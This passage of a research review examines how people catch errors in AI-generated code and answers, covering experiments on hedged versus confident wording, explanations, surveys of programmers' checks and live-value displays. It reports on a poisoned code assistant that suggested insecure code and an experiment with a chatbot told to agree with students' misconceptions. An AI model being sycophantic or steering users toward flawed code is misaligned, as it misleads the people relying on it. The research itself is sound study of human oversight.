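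Security experience had no significant effect in that study, and developers with it scored slightly lower on average than those without (1.95 against 2.20). The researchers counted anything from a short course to a job at a security company as security experience, so the developers in that group knew very different amounts. One developer trusted Gemini's code because they felt "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations."

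In the Codex experiment, the effect of security experience depended on the task. Participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs on the database task, while those with experience copied 7%. On the signing task, the shares were 15% and 17%, respectively. Many introductory security courses teach SQL injection, but the signing task involved a weak source of random numbers inside a library, a more specialized problem.

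These results make sense if people catch the kinds of error they have met before. Years of programming would then help only if they included the relevant experience. Knowing how `max()` handles ties, for example, helps a programmer catch one error but not another. To test this explanation, researchers would have to show the same faulty code to people who know the relevant rule and people who don't.

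### Planted errors and the missing comparison

In a planted-error experiment, researchers choose the faults in advance, so they know what each participant had a chance to catch. The assertion experiment is similar, except that its wrong assertions were a language model's own mistakes. Jost and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Oh and colleagues gave professional developers a poisoned code-writing tool, one manipulated to suggest insecure code. Those who used it were more likely to write insecure code. This shows that professionals can adopt planted flaws, but it does not compare flaws that are easy to see with those that are hard to see.

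No experiment described here varies only how visible an error is. The closest evidence is Kaufman and Murali's exploratory analysis of different kinds of assertion. Participants were more accurate at judging assertions that checked a value's type or compared numbers, and somewhat less accurate at judging those that contained an if-then condition. The researchers looked for these patterns after collecting the data, and the assertions also differed in length, complexity and subject.

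A direct test could use three versions of the function that counts two-letter pairs. The versions would have identical explanations and comments and differ by one word in the last line.

| Last line | Result | Easiest way to expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| `max(sorted(counts), key=counts.get)` | Correct | None needed |
| `min(sorted(counts), key=counts.get)` | Returns the rarest pair | Reading the line, or one run on "aaab" |
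| `max(counts, key=counts.get)` | Breaks some ties wrongly | A test on a string such as "tatagag" |

Researchers would assign the versions at random, let participants run the code, and record which checks they used. They would use the correct version to measure how often participants reject correct code. If 80% of participants caught the obvious error and 50% caught the silent one, about 40 people per version would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The researchers would also need to test more than one function, since detection rates can differ between functions as much as they did between `common` and `any_int`.

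## Experiments on confident tone and explanations

The Purdue interviews could not show whether ChatGPT's writing style made people miss errors, because every wrong answer came in the same style. Several experiments vary the wording of answers separately from their correctness. Most of them use trivia, medical questions or short texts, where the reader has no code to run.

### Five features that usually come together

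"Confident tone" can refer to several different things. The examples below all concern the faulty function that counts two-letter pairs and breaks ties wrongly.

| Feature | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated certainty | "I'm not sure this handles ties." | "I'm sure this handles ties." |
| Length | One sentence about the function | Three paragraphs making the same point |
| Step-by-step structure | A block of text | The same text as a numbered list |
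| Politeness | "Your idea won't work." | "Great idea! You're nearly there." |
| Explanation or code comment | The code alone | The code with a comment about ties |

A chatbot often supplies all five features at once, so a person who accepts its wrong answer can't easily say which one persuaded them. The distinction matters because a company could shorten its chatbot's answers without making them more hesitant, or add warnings without removing the explanations. Stated certainty also differs from the other features because it is a claim about the answer, so "I'm sure" can be unjustified in a way that a numbered list can't.

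### The menu option that did not exist

In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) observed what happens when all these features are present. They had 16 people without AI expertise use two chatbots for help with PowerPoint and Excel. One was plain GPT-4. The other, SoftAIBot, was GPT-4 with relevant passages from the software's documentation and tips on how to phrase requests. Each participant attempted two tasks with each chatbot, such as building an animated project timeline.

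One participant asked how to make a shape move in a zigzag. The plain chatbot replied with six numbered steps, and the fifth was to select "zigzag" from a list of motion paths, but PowerPoint had no such option. According to the researchers, the participant still trusted the chatbot after failing to find it, and later said they would doubt themselves before doubting AI. Ten of the 16 participants had trouble matching wrong instructions to the software, and only three recognized that a chatbot does not always give factual information.

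Khurana and colleagues also report that 14 of the 16 participants assumed SoftAIBot was correct just because its response was well formatted. This is their interpretation of what participants did and said. No participant saw the same instructions in a messy format, so the study can't show that the formatting caused the trust.

The study compares the two chatbots to test the effect of documentation and prompting tips, not tone. SoftAIBot's help was more accurate, at 64% against 38% for PowerPoint and 66% against 45% for Excel. Yet nobody finished a task with either chatbot, and participants' ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly. Trust did differ on the PowerPoint tasks, where 14 participants said they trusted SoftAIBot and only four trusted the plain chatbot. Participants also described SoftAIBot's instructions as more specific and easier to follow, so its structure and its accuracy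 may both have contributed. None of the experiments described below isolates the effect of step-by-step structure either.

### Stated certainty

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of wording in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw an answer from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and everyone could search the web. The system was right on four questions and wrong on four.

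One group saw only unhedged answers. For two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer stayed the same. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right.

Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often than those who saw none (75% against 81%) and answered more questions correctly (73% against 64%). General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better than general ones is weak.

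The next table shows the share of participants whose final answer matched the system's, separately for the system's right and wrong answers. These shares are converted from the researchers' estimates. This part of the analysis was exploratory.

| What participants saw | Matched a right answer | Matched a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 78% | 35% |
| AI answers, never hedged | 89% | 67% |
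| First-person group, answer without a hedge | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, answer with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| General group, answer without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| General group, answer with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

Seeing an AI answer raised the share of people giving the wrong answer by 32 percentage points. Adding a statement of uncertainty to the AI's answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points in one group and 15 in the other, but about half of the participants still accepted a wrong answer.

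The likely reason is that people rely on the AI's answer instead of looking elsewhere. Among people without the AI system, 93% reported searching the web, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. In the first-person group, a hedge raised that share from 23% to 34%. Hedging therefore led some people to check, as a programmer would need to do with doubtful code.

Other experiments had similar results. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers to exam and trivia questions and asked them to estimate the chance that each was correct. Each answer included one of three phrases: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each step up in certainty made people more confident in the answer, with a Bayes factor above 100, meaning the data were over 100 times as likely if the wording made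 a difference as if it made none. The Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of the effect.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) illustrates how much a single phrase can affect whether people rely on an answer. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgments per phrase. The differences are much larger than in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, perhaps because that experiment followed each hedge with a full, sourced answer that gave people other reasons to believe it.

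All three experiments measure whether people believe or follow an answer, whereas *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tests whether people notice errors when asked to find them. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, under hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in 1,500 texts, including some written to be simple or complex. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

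The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, especially in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without special instructions, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

This is evidence that an assertive style makes errors harder to notice, even for people who are looking for them. But the comparison is less clean than one that changes only an opening phrase, because the models wrote new text for each style. The errors therefore differed, and some may have been harder to find. The researchers who supplied the expert judgments also had a hypothesis about the result and acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

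The experiments show that stated certainty affects belief. It is less clear that chatbots often mislead people by claiming to be certain. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a test of how language models express themselves, only 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive, while 75.3% had no hedge. Similarly, in the Purdue word counts, chatbot answers had fewer tentative words than human answers but no more words like "always". In ordinary use, readers are more likely to see a plain statement with no warning than an explicit "I am certain".

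### Length, explanations and comments

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations as well as their certainty. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

People were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in those with none (Bayes factor above 100), and long explanations raised their confidence further (Bayes factor 25). But explanations didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favors no real difference.

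In signal detection terms, the explanations lowered people's threshold for accepting answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 308 people, where explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or the explanation contradicted itself, so an explanation can also help expose an error if it contains something to check.

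The results look different when people can inspect what the text explains. Written directions in the maze experiments did not make people more likely to accept a wrong exit. Kaufman and Murali found no overall effect of comments on how accurately programmers judged assertions, although incomplete comments may have done some harm. In both cases people could see the maze or the code on the screen, whereas someone reading about an unfamiliar medical condition has little besides the explanation to judge by. This could explain the difference, but the experiments also used different tasks, participants and measures.

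Comments are a poor substitute for inspecting the code. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, evaluated code comments written by three language models and found that about a fifth of the best model's comments contained demonstrably inaccurate statements. The study did not measure how many readers believed those statements.

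### Politeness and agreement

A polite chatbot may also avoid telling users that they are wrong. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user too much, even when the user is mistaken. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a cooperative, non-confrontational tone may seem trustworthy and make people less vigilant, but does not test this.

In the closest experiment, reported in *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to improve two short programs that train a machine-learning model to sort data into two groups. Each program ran without trouble but contained four planted mistakes that made the model's predictions worse. In one program, for example, the model was *overfitting*, meaning it learned its training examples too closely and did badly on new ones.

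Each student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other. Both were based on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the researchers told the agreeable one to support the student's beliefs. If a student asked how to fix *underfitting*, the opposite problem, the agreeable chatbot was likely to help with that, while the corrective one was likely to point out the mistake.

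The researchers scored the finished models on new data, setting the original program at 0% and the fully repaired one at 100%. On this scale, students improved their models by an average of 49% with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one (p = 0.003). They rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

The students could run their programs and see the scores at any time, but that did not protect them. A low score shows that something is wrong but not what, so a student whose mistaken theory has just been confirmed may keep changing the wrong setting.

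The agreeable chatbot also gave worse advice, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of politeness. When another language model compared the two chatbots' answers to questions containing a misconception, it rated the corrective chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the agreeable one 23%. A student who followed both equally would have done worse with the agreeable one, regardless of its tone. To test politeness alone, Bo and colleagues would have needed one chatbot that corrected mistakes warmly and another that corrected them bluntly.

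### When hedging helps

Hedging also makes people reject right answers. In the general group of the medical experiment, a hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 15 points and with right answers by about 12. Participants still gained slightly, because the system was wrong half the time.

With a more accurate system, the same hedges would have done harm. If hedges appear at random, they improve people's overall accuracy only when

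p > l / (g + l)

Here p is the share of answers that are wrong, g is the fall in agreement with wrong answers, and l is the fall in agreement with right ones. For the general hedges, g is 15.2 points and l is 11.7, so the system would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time for the hedges to help overall. For the first-person hedges, g is 8.4 and l is 3.0, so the threshold is about 26%. These thresholds are rough because they come from exploratory estimates. They also treat rejecting a right answer as just as bad as accepting a wrong one, which overstates the harm of rejecting a right answer if the programmer only has to run one more test.

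Hedges help more if they appear mainly on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged recorded moves in a puzzle game. An AI system had to pick the piece its human partner described, and the partner could not see the board. With the system's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from right ones (AUC 0.50).

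The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and an expression of doubt on moves they knew to be wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones. But in real use, the wrong moves aren't known in advance. When the researchers used the model's uncertainty to decide where to express doubt, which flagged errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to those doubts but did not make better decisions.

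Kim and colleagues report that accuracy in the medical experiment rose from 64% to 73% with first-person hedges. Poelitz and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, which does not match that result. The two teams' results are still compatible, because the improvement depends on how often the system was wrong.

The hedges that models produce unprompted are also poor warnings. *Wrong with Confidence* found hedges in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but a person who checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors.

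A model's internal probabilities may indicate whether its answer is right better than its prose does. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, the probabilities a model assigned to its answers separated right ones from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The ratings of people who read its ordinary explanations had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers kept only the judgments in which the explanation's stated certainty matched the model's probability, people's ratings were more accurate. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew enough to find a better answer, whereas a programmer who takes a warning seriously can at least test the code.

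In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study with software practitioners, participants complained that generated changes to several files look equally reliable even when the model's confidence in them may differ greatly. A reviewer then has to check everything with the same care. These complaints come from people who face the problem, but they don't show whether hedges would solve it.

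### When running the code can overrule the prose

Tone should matter most for errors that a quick run does not expose. Suppose two programmers receive the same code, one with a hedged explanation and the other with a confident one. The first thinks there is a 20% chance of an error, and the second thinks there is a 5% chance. The table uses the earlier formula to show what each should estimate after running the code, assuming that correct code never produces an error message.

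| Result of the run | After hedged prose | After assured prose |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 100% | 100% |
| No message, if runs expose half of all errors | 11% | 3% |
| No message, if runs expose one error in ten | 18% | 5% |

Suppose two programmers receive the same code, one with a confident explanation and the other with a less confident one. If running the code produces an error message, the difference in tone no longer affects their judgment. If the code runs cleanly but the run could have exposed few errors, each programmer's trust in the code barely changes. The one who read the confident explanation therefore sees less reason to check further, even though the risk of an error is the same for both.

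In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks whether code meets its specification. Two said they trusted ChatGPT because they could verify its suggestions with Dafny, while two others said they distrusted it because it was overconfident when wrong. These are four students' own explanations, and the study did not vary the chatbot's tone.

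The argument has two weak points. It depends on people running the code, but confident prose may lead some of them not to bother, and then they can miss obvious errors too. It also depends on people blaming the answer when something fails. The person looking for the zigzag option could see that it was not there, which is equivalent to getting an error message, but still doubted themselves more than the chatbot. Beginners may often react this way because they know that they make mistakes.

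None of the experiments described here tests whether tone matters more for silent errors. The earlier design with three versions of the pair-counting function could test this if each version came with either a hedged or a confident explanation.

Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose confident wording reduced detection of the silent error from 60% to 40%, but detection of the obvious error only from 85% to 80%. The experiment would have to detect the difference between those two drops, 15 percentage points. For an 80% chance of doing so at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 270 judgments for each combination of error and wording, or nearly 1,100 in all, not counting judgments of correct code. Even if each participant judged ten functions, the experiment would need more than 100 programmers.

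## How programmers check code at work: recordings and surveys

The experiments so far measure how many errors people miss when researchers choose the code and the questions. To find out which checks programmers choose themselves, researchers have recorded some people programming and asked others to describe a recent task. The results seem to conflict. Programmers in the recordings spend a large part of their time checking the AI tool's suggestions, but few survey respondents mention the tests and documentation that would expose a silent error.

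### Where the time goes

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers from one large organization as they used GitHub Copilot. The version they used, from August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, was an autocomplete. Whenever the programmer paused, it showed suggested code in grey, which the programmer could accept with one key. Each participant had up to 20 minutes for a task, such as filling gaps in a dataset. They then watched the recording and labeled each short segment with one of 12 activities.

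Programmers spent 22.4% of the average session thinking about or verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity. The share rises to 34.3% if it includes the time they spent editing suggestions they had accepted. Writing new code took 14%. People varied widely, but all except one spent at least a tenth of the session verifying.

Participants sometimes accepted suggestions before checking them. Mozannar and colleagues counted 61 stretches in which someone put off thinking about a suggestion, nearly always by accepting it first, which is roughly one in six of the accepted suggestions. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colors, which make it easier to read. Others were receiving a function one line at a time and could not judge a line that depended on code Copilot had not yet written.

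When participants accepted a suggestion and put off checking it, they went straight back to check it 53% of the time. They edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they checked before accepting. So accepting a suggestion did not always mean that the programmer thought it was right. A company that measures quality by counting accepted suggestions will include some that nobody has judged yet.

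### Checking a planned solution and an unfamiliar one

How programmers check generated code also depends on whether they had already planned it. O'Brien and colleagues summarize an early study of Copilot by Barke, James and Polikarpova (2023), which found that programmers switch between two ways of working and check the code differently in each. In *acceleration*, the tool completes code that the programmer has already planned. In *exploration*, the programmer uses the tool to find out how the problem could be solved.

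One would expect a difference, because a plan gives the programmer something to compare the code with. Someone who had planned to write `max(sorted(counts), key=counts.get)` may notice at a glance that `sorted` is missing from the suggestion. A programmer who asked a chatbot how to find the most frequent pair has no such line in mind, so they can compare the answer only with their original request and have to work out separately what the code does with ties.

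Programmers' questions to chatbots are probably exploratory more often than their uses of autocomplete are. If so, recordings of autocomplete use understate how hard it is to check many chatbot answers.

### Eye movements and repeated runs

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs partly written by Copilot. The Copilot-written parts contained 12 known errors. Participants had 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code. They could run it and ask Copilot for help, but could not browse the internet. An eye tracker recorded where they looked, and the IDE logged what they did.

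The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group repaired 58% of the errors, compared with 45% in the other group (p = 0.04). The informed participants also reported more effort, and their eyes rested on words for longer in total (254 seconds per task against 207), a common sign of attention. In the other group, 11 of the 14 participants had not realized that a machine had written the code.

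The groups were small and the researchers compared many measures, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Like the informed group, someone who has just asked a chatbot for code knows where it came from, but a colleague who reviews it later may not.

Even the informed participants left about two in five errors unrepaired, although their whole task was to find and repair errors. They may have noticed some of these errors but failed to fix them, or run out of time.

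Participants routinely checked code by running it, about 7.5 times per task on average. They used the debugger, which pauses a program so that the user can follow it step by step, only 2.4 times. But running a program can fail to reveal some of the errors they faced. In one program, Copilot had written a series of conditions that returned the answers to the sample problems, so the code could give the right output for the samples without solving the general problem. Participants who read it were puzzled by the fixed numbers 1, 2 and 3.

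Another program created records for zoo animals. Copilot's code gave lions feathers and the wrong conservation status. Most readers will see at once that the feathers are wrong, but to catch the wrong status they would normally have to compare the code with the task document, which served as the specification. The participants who knew about Copilot spent less time on that document than the others (49 seconds against 67).

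Tang and colleagues conclude that the informed group concentrated more on the comments, which had served as Copilot's instructions, but their figures do not clearly support this. The ratio of time on code to time on comments was higher in the informed group, which would mean they spent relatively less time on the comments. The difference was also not significant at the usual 0.05 level.

Both recordings are now dated, because they show people judging short completions or prepared pieces of code rather than the long replies and finished changes that newer tools deliver.

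### The same people with and without an assistant

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) had 20 students, nearly all graduate students, each solve two Python tasks with Copilot's chat and two without it. Copilot ran on GPT-4.1 with autocomplete switched off, so it wrote code only when someone asked. The study was about creativity, but the researchers also recorded how often and for how long each student tested and debugged the code.

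Without the assistant, participants checked often and briefly. One printed intermediate results and repeatedly tested small parts to avoid debugging everything at once. With the assistant, participants checked less often, but each check lasted longer. The differences were not statistically significant, so the recordings do not show that the assistant changed the amount of checking. The pattern still makes sense, because a person who writes code line by line can test each piece as it is finished, whereas a chatbot delivers the whole function at once.

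Sixteen participants let Copilot write the code, and 11 of them then examined the result by hand. One said he never trusted the model and tried its code on different examples. Another gave Copilot the task without reading it, then looked at whether the output matched the question. "I didn't have to think about anything," he said. If the chatbot's code leaves out a requirement, someone who checks the output this quickly can miss the omission.

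Four participants wrote the code themselves and used Copilot to check it, for example by asking for test cases. These can include unusual inputs the programmer had not considered. But when Copilot also writes the code, the same misreading of the task may appear in both its code and its tests, as happened with the coding agents.

The assistant helped overall. Two expert raters judged the underlying idea fully correct in 32 of the 40 assisted solutions, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones. Only five assisted solutions produced an error when run, so at least three of the eight with a flawed idea ran without one. Participants submitted these as finished, although they had no strict time limit and could have checked further.

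Saghi and colleagues did not let participants use documentation or the web, so their study, like the eye-tracking study, cannot show how often people would look something up.

### What people report about their own checks

A survey can cover real work, where programmers have documentation, tests and colleagues available. But questions about trust, like those in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, do not show which checks programmers make.

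In July and August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who program to describe one recent task for which they used an AI tool, and how they decided that the output was acceptable. Of the 527 descriptions, 506 were clear enough to classify. Nearly all respondents came from the United States, most of them from universities. The typical respondent had six years of programming experience, and 62% named ChatGPT as their main tool.

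| Check mentioned | Share of 506 descriptions |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot or other picture | 16.2% |
| Own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Comparison with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asking the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
| A test suite | 2.8% |
| Another person | 2.0% |
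| Calculation by hand | 1.2% |
| A second AI tool | 0.4% |

The shares overlap because 44% of respondents mentioned more than one check. Those who read the code often ran it too.

The researchers distinguish checks that stay within the exchange with the tool from checks that bring in something independent. Running the code and asking the chatbot to explain it are useful, but neither supplies a separate idea of the right answer. References, known results, other people, hand calculations and a second AI tool at least partly supply one. Together they appear 101 times in the table, so at most one description in five mentioned any of them.

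Respondents may have made checks they didn't mention, because they answered briefly and from memory, and the researchers classified only what they wrote. Someone who described looking at a plot must have run the code that drew it, but the researchers counted this as running the code only if the person said so. They also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the respondent clearly meant a test suite. A programmer who had carefully tried "tatagag" but wrote only "I tested it" would therefore appear in the first row of the table.

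The figures are therefore lower bounds on what people did. The researchers also note a possible bias in the other direction, since some respondents may have wanted to appear more diligent than they were.

About 29% of respondents said they used unit tests at least half the time in their programming, and 34% said the same of code review, in which another person reads the code. So more of them write tests than the 2.8% who mentioned tests when describing a task. Either they seldom tested the code from that task, or they did not think the tests worth mentioning. Still, a great many descriptions would have to leave out tests and documentation for these to be as common as running the code.

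### Different tasks, different checks

The survey also shows that people adapt their checks to the task. The table gives the share of descriptions in which running the code was the only check and the share that included more than one check.

| Task | Running the code was the only check | More than one check |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 35% | 38% |
| Preparing data | 21% | About half |
| Statistical analysis | 13% | 51% |
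| Mathematical or scientific computing | 12% | 58% |

People doing mathematical work compared results with textbook examples, checked derivations step by step or worked out a few values by hand. When debugging, many pasted an error message into the chatbot and then ran the new code to see whether the message still appeared.

That may be enough checking for a missing bracket, but the audit by Nogueira and colleagues showed that a repair can remove an error message and leave a silent error behind. O'Brien and colleagues cannot tell from the descriptions whether people were making small repairs or changing things until the message went away.

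For plots, 56 of 100 respondents looked at the picture, and one called the result "literally visually validated". This works well for checking the color of a line or the position of a label, but poorly for checking the data behind the plot. If a program pairs pupils with scores through `zip()` and loses the last pupil, the bar chart will have one bar fewer but look just as tidy.

Respondents were somewhat less confident in their evaluation when they described debugging (3.9 out of 5, against 4.2 for other tasks) and more confident when they described plots (4.3 against 4.1). In these two cases, confidence was higher when the result was easier to see. But confidence had no reliable relation to the checks respondents reported, and almost none to the number of checks (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect relation).

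In the survey, more experienced programmers did not report doing more checks than less experienced ones, or different kinds of checks. They may still notice far more than a beginner when they inspect a table, but the survey could not measure that.

### Many checks of a few seconds each

Dividing the verification time by the number of suggestions largely resolves the apparent conflict between the recordings and the survey. In the sessions that Mozannar and colleagues recorded, participants worked for an average of 12.2 minutes and saw about 49 Copilot suggestions each. They spent 22.4% of that time, or about 2.7 minutes, verifying suggestions, which is little more than three seconds per suggestion. Even if they had verified only the third of suggestions that they accepted, they would have spent about ten seconds on each.

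The suggestions were only about 70 characters long, and ten seconds is enough to notice `min` where the code needs `max`. It is hardly enough to read how `max()` treats ties, construct a string that would expose the mistake and work out the right answer. A programmer can therefore make many quick checks and still miss a silent error that requires a particular check.

The researchers' labels also support this. "Verifying" meant thinking about a suggestion, while running or testing code and looking up documentation had separate labels. Tang and colleagues cite a total of 38% of session time from the same recordings for verifying suggestions, testing or debugging, and editing written code. Subtracting the 22.4% for verifying leaves about 16% for the other activities, including editing, so testing and debugging took at most that much.

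Programmers commonly ran code in every source that measured it. They seem to rarely run it on an input chosen to break it and compare the output with a known answer. Some survey respondents did this. One made two small data files "for which the answer was easily determined" and ran the code on them. Another tried a statistical method on a small dataset with a known result. These checks need more preparation than an ordinary run, but far less than a full test suite.

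This explanation combines evidence from different people using different tools. The recordings are of people using an autocomplete tool that interrupted them with short suggestions, while the people surveyed mostly used ChatGPT. A chatbot's answer is longer, and its reader may spend minutes on it. None of these recordings measures how people divide that time between reading, running, testing and looking things up when they are free to do all four.

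### Why people stop at a quick check

The reason people give most plainly for not reading code carefully is time. One respondent to the survey admitted that as the work gets longer and more complicated, "the less I read it", and that they rely on running the code instead. Another usually reviewed the code only after seeing that it worked, and concluded that they were "frequently running untested code". Both kept the quick check of running the code and dropped or postponed the slower one of reading it, as the cost-benefit account of checking predicts.

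A longer check also interrupts the work. Fourteen of the 21 programmers who used the early Copilot agreed that it helped them stay in the flow and spend less time searching for information. Leaving the editor to read a manual would lose part of that benefit. In the eye-tracking study, one participant called switching between the instructions and the code "annoying and challenging", even though both were on the same computer.

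People sometimes lack the knowledge to check code. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) analyzed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates in Sweden who built software in teams for eight weeks. In a pattern he calls *verification bypass*, students add code that appears to work, without knowing enough to see what is wrong with it. The errors show up later, when the program runs.

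Students often turn to a chatbot because they do not understand a topic, so those who most need to check its answer are the least able to. Telling them to verify everything will not help much if they cannot recognize a wrong answer. Similarly, in the survey of researchers, respondents with less than about four years of experience tended to be more confident in the tool than in their own ability to do the task, while more experienced respondents tended to be more confident in themselves.

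Unlike any of the recordings, the diaries cover real projects over several weeks. One student found that code that had worked at first was very hard to change later, because they did not understand even its basic syntax. But Ahmad does not report how many students skipped verification. To show that students discovered problems late, he quotes a diary passage about a long answer that was not useful, which the student evidently noticed. Other students wrote that they always double-checked, or rewrote the code until they understood it.

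A programmer who does not understand a colleague's code can ask what the colleague was thinking. One participant in the eye-tracking study pointed out that this does not work with Copilot. A chatbot will explain its code if asked, but the explanation and the code come from the same source, so the explanation may repeat any mistake in the code.

Scientists often write a program because they do not know what the data will show, so they may have no right answer to compare its output with. If the program reports that a treatment raises the average by 3%, the figure may look reasonable even if the code has silently left out some of the patients. Respondents checked whether results were plausible, which catches an average age of 400 but not one that is off by two years. Testing the code on a small example with a known answer would catch more errors, but only those that the example triggers.

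Many people also use the chatbot to avoid reading documentation, which makes documentation less useful as a check. One respondent described ChatGPT as a "shortcut to digest the documentation" for plotting functions, and a participant in the eye-tracking study thought Copilot could replace both web searches and the original documentation. Programmers used to come across a function's warnings while looking up how to call it. Now the chatbot supplies the call, so the only reason left to read the documentation is to check the answer. If a chatbot answer wrongly states that `round()` rounds halves up, a programmer who hoped to avoid the documentation may never read the page that contradicts it.

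## Experiments with tools that make errors visible

If programmers miss silent errors because the right check takes too long, a tool that shortens the check should help them catch more. If they miss errors because nothing makes them suspicious, they need a tool that draws attention to the doubtful part of the code. Experiments with these tools therefore also test why programmers miss errors, although a tool can work for more than one reason.

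### Showing values as the code runs

In *live programming*, the editor keeps running the code and shows the values next to the lines that produce them. Ferdowsi and colleagues built a Python editor that combined this display with an AI assistant, and tested it partly on the pair-counting task. Of their 17 participants, mostly students, eight used the display. The other nine had a Run button and needed to add print commands to see intermediate values.

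Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and each task came with five AI-written suggestions. None of the suggestions for the pair-counting task were correct. The other task was to use pandas, a Python library for data analysis, to fill gaps in a table of data about dogs, and two of its suggestions were correct.

Six attempts to validate the suggestions failed, all in the group without the display. In the pair-counting task, three people submitted code that broke ties incorrectly and believed it was correct. One never ran the code. The other two tried only one suggestion on the sample input and didn't notice that two pairs had the same count or that other suggestions gave different results. One of them had relied on a comment describing alphabetical order, which the code did not implement.

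In the pandas task, three people ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions worked, an outcome the researchers call underreliance. One of them, the same person who had believed the comment, added a print command to each suggestion and ran them all, but then "forgot which ones looked decent."

Five of the eight people with the display found the tie problem by seeing in the intermediate values that several pairs had the same count. Only one person without the display found it that way.

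For each task, three of the nine people without the display failed, and none of the eight people with it did. If the display made no difference, all three failures would fall in the group without it about 12% of the time and in the group with it about 8% of the time. These probabilities add up to the reported p-value of 0.206, so neither task alone provides strong evidence that the display made a difference.

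When people are counted instead of tasks, five of nine failed at least once without the display, and none of eight did with it. The same test then gives a p-value of about 0.03. But the researchers did not plan this comparison, and it groups people who accepted wrong code with people who ran out of time. Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that the display leads to more accurate judgments, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

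The display did not clearly save time. In the pair-counting task, the typical participant took almost four minutes longer with it, but the gap disappears if we exclude participants who submitted wrong code. Those participants had finished early because they stopped checking too soon.

Live values let a programmer spot some silent errors as easily as on an ordinary run, but only if the input triggers them. The researchers' sample input contained a tie. On "banana", the display would show two pairs with a count of 2, which could alert the programmer to the problem of ties even though the final answer is right. On "aaab", it would show nothing suspicious. A web shop open to SQL injection would also look normal if the programmer typed only ordinary names. The display needs a complete program and small inputs, and it may draw attention away from the code. In the pandas task, people with the display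 spent about 14% of their time in the panel that showed the suggestions, compared with 30% for people without it.

### Tests that a tool proposes

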